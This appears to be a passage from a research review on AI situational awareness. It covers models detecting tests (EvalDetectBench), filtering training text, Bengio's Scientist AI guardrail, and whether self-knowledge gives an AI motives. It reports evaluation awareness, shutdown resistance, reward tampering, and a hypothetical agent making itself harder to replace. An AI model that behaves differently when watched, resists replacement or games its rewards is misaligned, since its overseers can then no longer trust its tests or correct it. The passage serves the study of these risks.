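Later work has focused on whether models recognise tests, because a model that can do so may behave better in a test than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

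The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found a maximum of 0.83 on a different set of 1,000 transcripts, and 0.95 on the subset that showed agents at work.

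These figures measure how well a model ranks transcripts, not how often it is right about a single one. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used only real sessions and asked the models two questions about each, and about half of the answers still pointed to a test. Every model rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, so the answers depended partly on writing style. A purchasing system with the same weakness might often mistake a real sales manager for a tester.

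Success at the task is also weak evidence of first-person knowledge. A human could classify the same transcripts, and a model can do so without thinking that it is an AI or that somebody is testing it now. Li and colleagues say they measure what models can do when asked, not how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

Models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they sometimes suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

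A model that makes no such remarks may still suspect a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a newer model, mentioned being tested about as often in tests as in real use, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report does not treat this as evidence that Beam was unaware of being tested.

According to the review, the evidence on situational awareness is conflicted. A model may recognise a public test because it has memorised the questions, or describe its training in learned phrases. In a 2025 study by Phuong and others, rated methodologically strong in the review, models failed tasks that required situational awareness in a restricted environment.

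This uncertainty matters to a firm that wants to check its system before using it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test results support narrower claims about real use when models respond to being tested. Suppose the chair maker tests whether its system tells ten invented suppliers that it is an AI. If the system can tell that the suppliers are invented, a perfect score is weak evidence of how it would treat the real supplier.

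### Filtering what a model reads about AI

Developers who want to limit self-knowledge could start with the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data.

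The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. A third model was trained on unfiltered text, about 1% of which consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behave well. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time.

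After further training as assistants, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests and the ordinary model 0.49, so a small model can apparently lose most of what it would have read about AI without becoming much less capable. But the filter left basic knowledge about AI in place, and the reported results cover choices in scenarios, not self-knowledge, so they do not show that filtering would keep a model from knowing that it is an AI or that people can turn it off.

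Filtering would be harder for an executive AI. The chair maker's system, for example, needs information about how suppliers, job applicants and company owners react to AI, and a broad filter would remove much of it. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still want to remove specific material, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when somebody is watching. A developer could remove those discussions and keep the bargaining experiments.

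Even then, the system would read new text every day at work. A supplier might forward an article about a rival's purchasing system that the developer shut down after a bad deal, and a filter on the training text would not block that article.

Training a model on documents about AI systems that misbehave may also have some benefits. Tice and colleagues trained a fourth model on extra documents of this kind. At first it chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. After both models had received the same assistant training, it chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. This may be because later training can more easily correct a kind of behaviour that the model has already learned to represent.

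### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more radical limit, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a machine without built-in situational awareness or lasting goals. It answers questions with probabilities and keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages in building and using such a predictor. Software first rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. If a sales manager writes that he cannot go below €950 a tonne, the data record only that he wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The predictor then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. When the predictor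 is in use, separate code that people can audit controls what it is asked and whether its answers are released.

In this version, the predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, so it must represent those answers in some way. Its design therefore does not rely on keeping it ignorant of itself. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no preference about which effects follow.

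The surrounding code includes a guardrail that withholds an output if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the chair maker wants to prevent the sales manager from signing a contract while believing he is dealing with a human. A draft email would raise the probability of this from 2% to 10%. The log-odds would rise by 1.7, from about −3.9 to −2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would stop the email.

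Bengio and colleagues also offer a proof about harms that would take many coordinated errors, such as an AI system gathering resources or escaping human oversight. Under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They expect both to be small because few possible predictors would make exactly the errors that such a harm requires, and nothing in training rewards those errors.

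The proof is not yet backed by experimental evidence. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its team has proposed experiments to test the proof's assumptions.

A system built around such a predictor could probably comply with a disclosure duty. The predictor would estimate how likely the supplier is to accept €900 a tonne from an agent labelled as an AI, and the surrounding code would choose the offer and add the label. The predictor would need AI status only as a fact about the agent, not about itself.

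Executive work poses a greater risk than disclosure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Feeding it new observations could also give it situational awareness. Negotiating by email would involve both, because the system's answers would be sent to the supplier and each reply would be a new observation. The 2026 proof covers only the predictor, not agents built around it, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research.

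The guardrail is also an imperfect fit for business. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the cautious choice, but it can also cause harm, for instance if a chair factory runs out of steel because its system did not reply. They also acknowledge that outputs acceptable one at a time could add up to something worse. For example, a purchasing system might ask for a slightly higher spending limit every month, and no single request would look dangerous.

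A firm could use the predictor only to check the plans of an ordinary purchasing system. This resembles the guardrail role that LawZero has in mind for monitoring other AIs. The predictor might stop a dangerous plan, but it wouldn't change what the purchasing system knows about itself.

### Whether self-knowledge gives a system a motive

A system that knows people can turn it off has no reason to resist unless being turned off would frustrate one of its objectives. Hadshar lists situational awareness as one precondition of the risk, alongside capability and goal-directedness, and treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as further claims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise holds that the danger requires goals and the means to act as well as intelligence.

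This is less reassuring for an executive AI, because a firm gives it targets. A purchasing system with a target for steel costs will miss that target if somebody turns the system off halfway through the year. Bengio and colleagues cite 2026 work by Schlatter and others in which AI systems resisted shutdown when they had not completed their objectives.

Self-knowledge might also change what a system pursues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares a system trained with rewards to a bear trained to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is strong enough, it can take the fish instead. A system that understands that its rewards are numbers in a computer's memory might conclude that changing the numbers is better than doing the task. It would then have a reason to stop people from interfering. To reason this way, the system has to know how its developers trained it, and it does not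 learn that from disclosure duties or suppliers' questions.

Results from Tice and colleagues suggest another way self-knowledge could affect motives. They gave every untuned model the same description of itself as an AI, but the models' choices depended on how their training text portrayed AI systems. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned option far less often than the others. "I am an AI" may therefore serve partly as a cue for how to behave. If so, developers can try to change what models associate with the cue instead of removing it.

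Removing self-knowledge would also undermine honesty. A purchasing system that lacks the relevant facts about itself, like Claudius when it took itself for a human, may deceive the sales manager without intending to and will not know that it has anything to disclose.

An AI needs some of the same knowledge to accept correction. Suppose the chair maker tells Agent 7 that a new model will replace it at six o'clock and asks it to leave notes on its open orders. A planner that believes it is a human manager may treat the message as a mistake or a fraud and keep buying steel. One that knows it is the system being replaced can write the notes and stop, though it could also use the remaining hours to make itself harder to replace. Both responses require it to know that the message is about itself, so a developer who removed that knowledge to prevent resistance would also make an orderly handover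 less likely.
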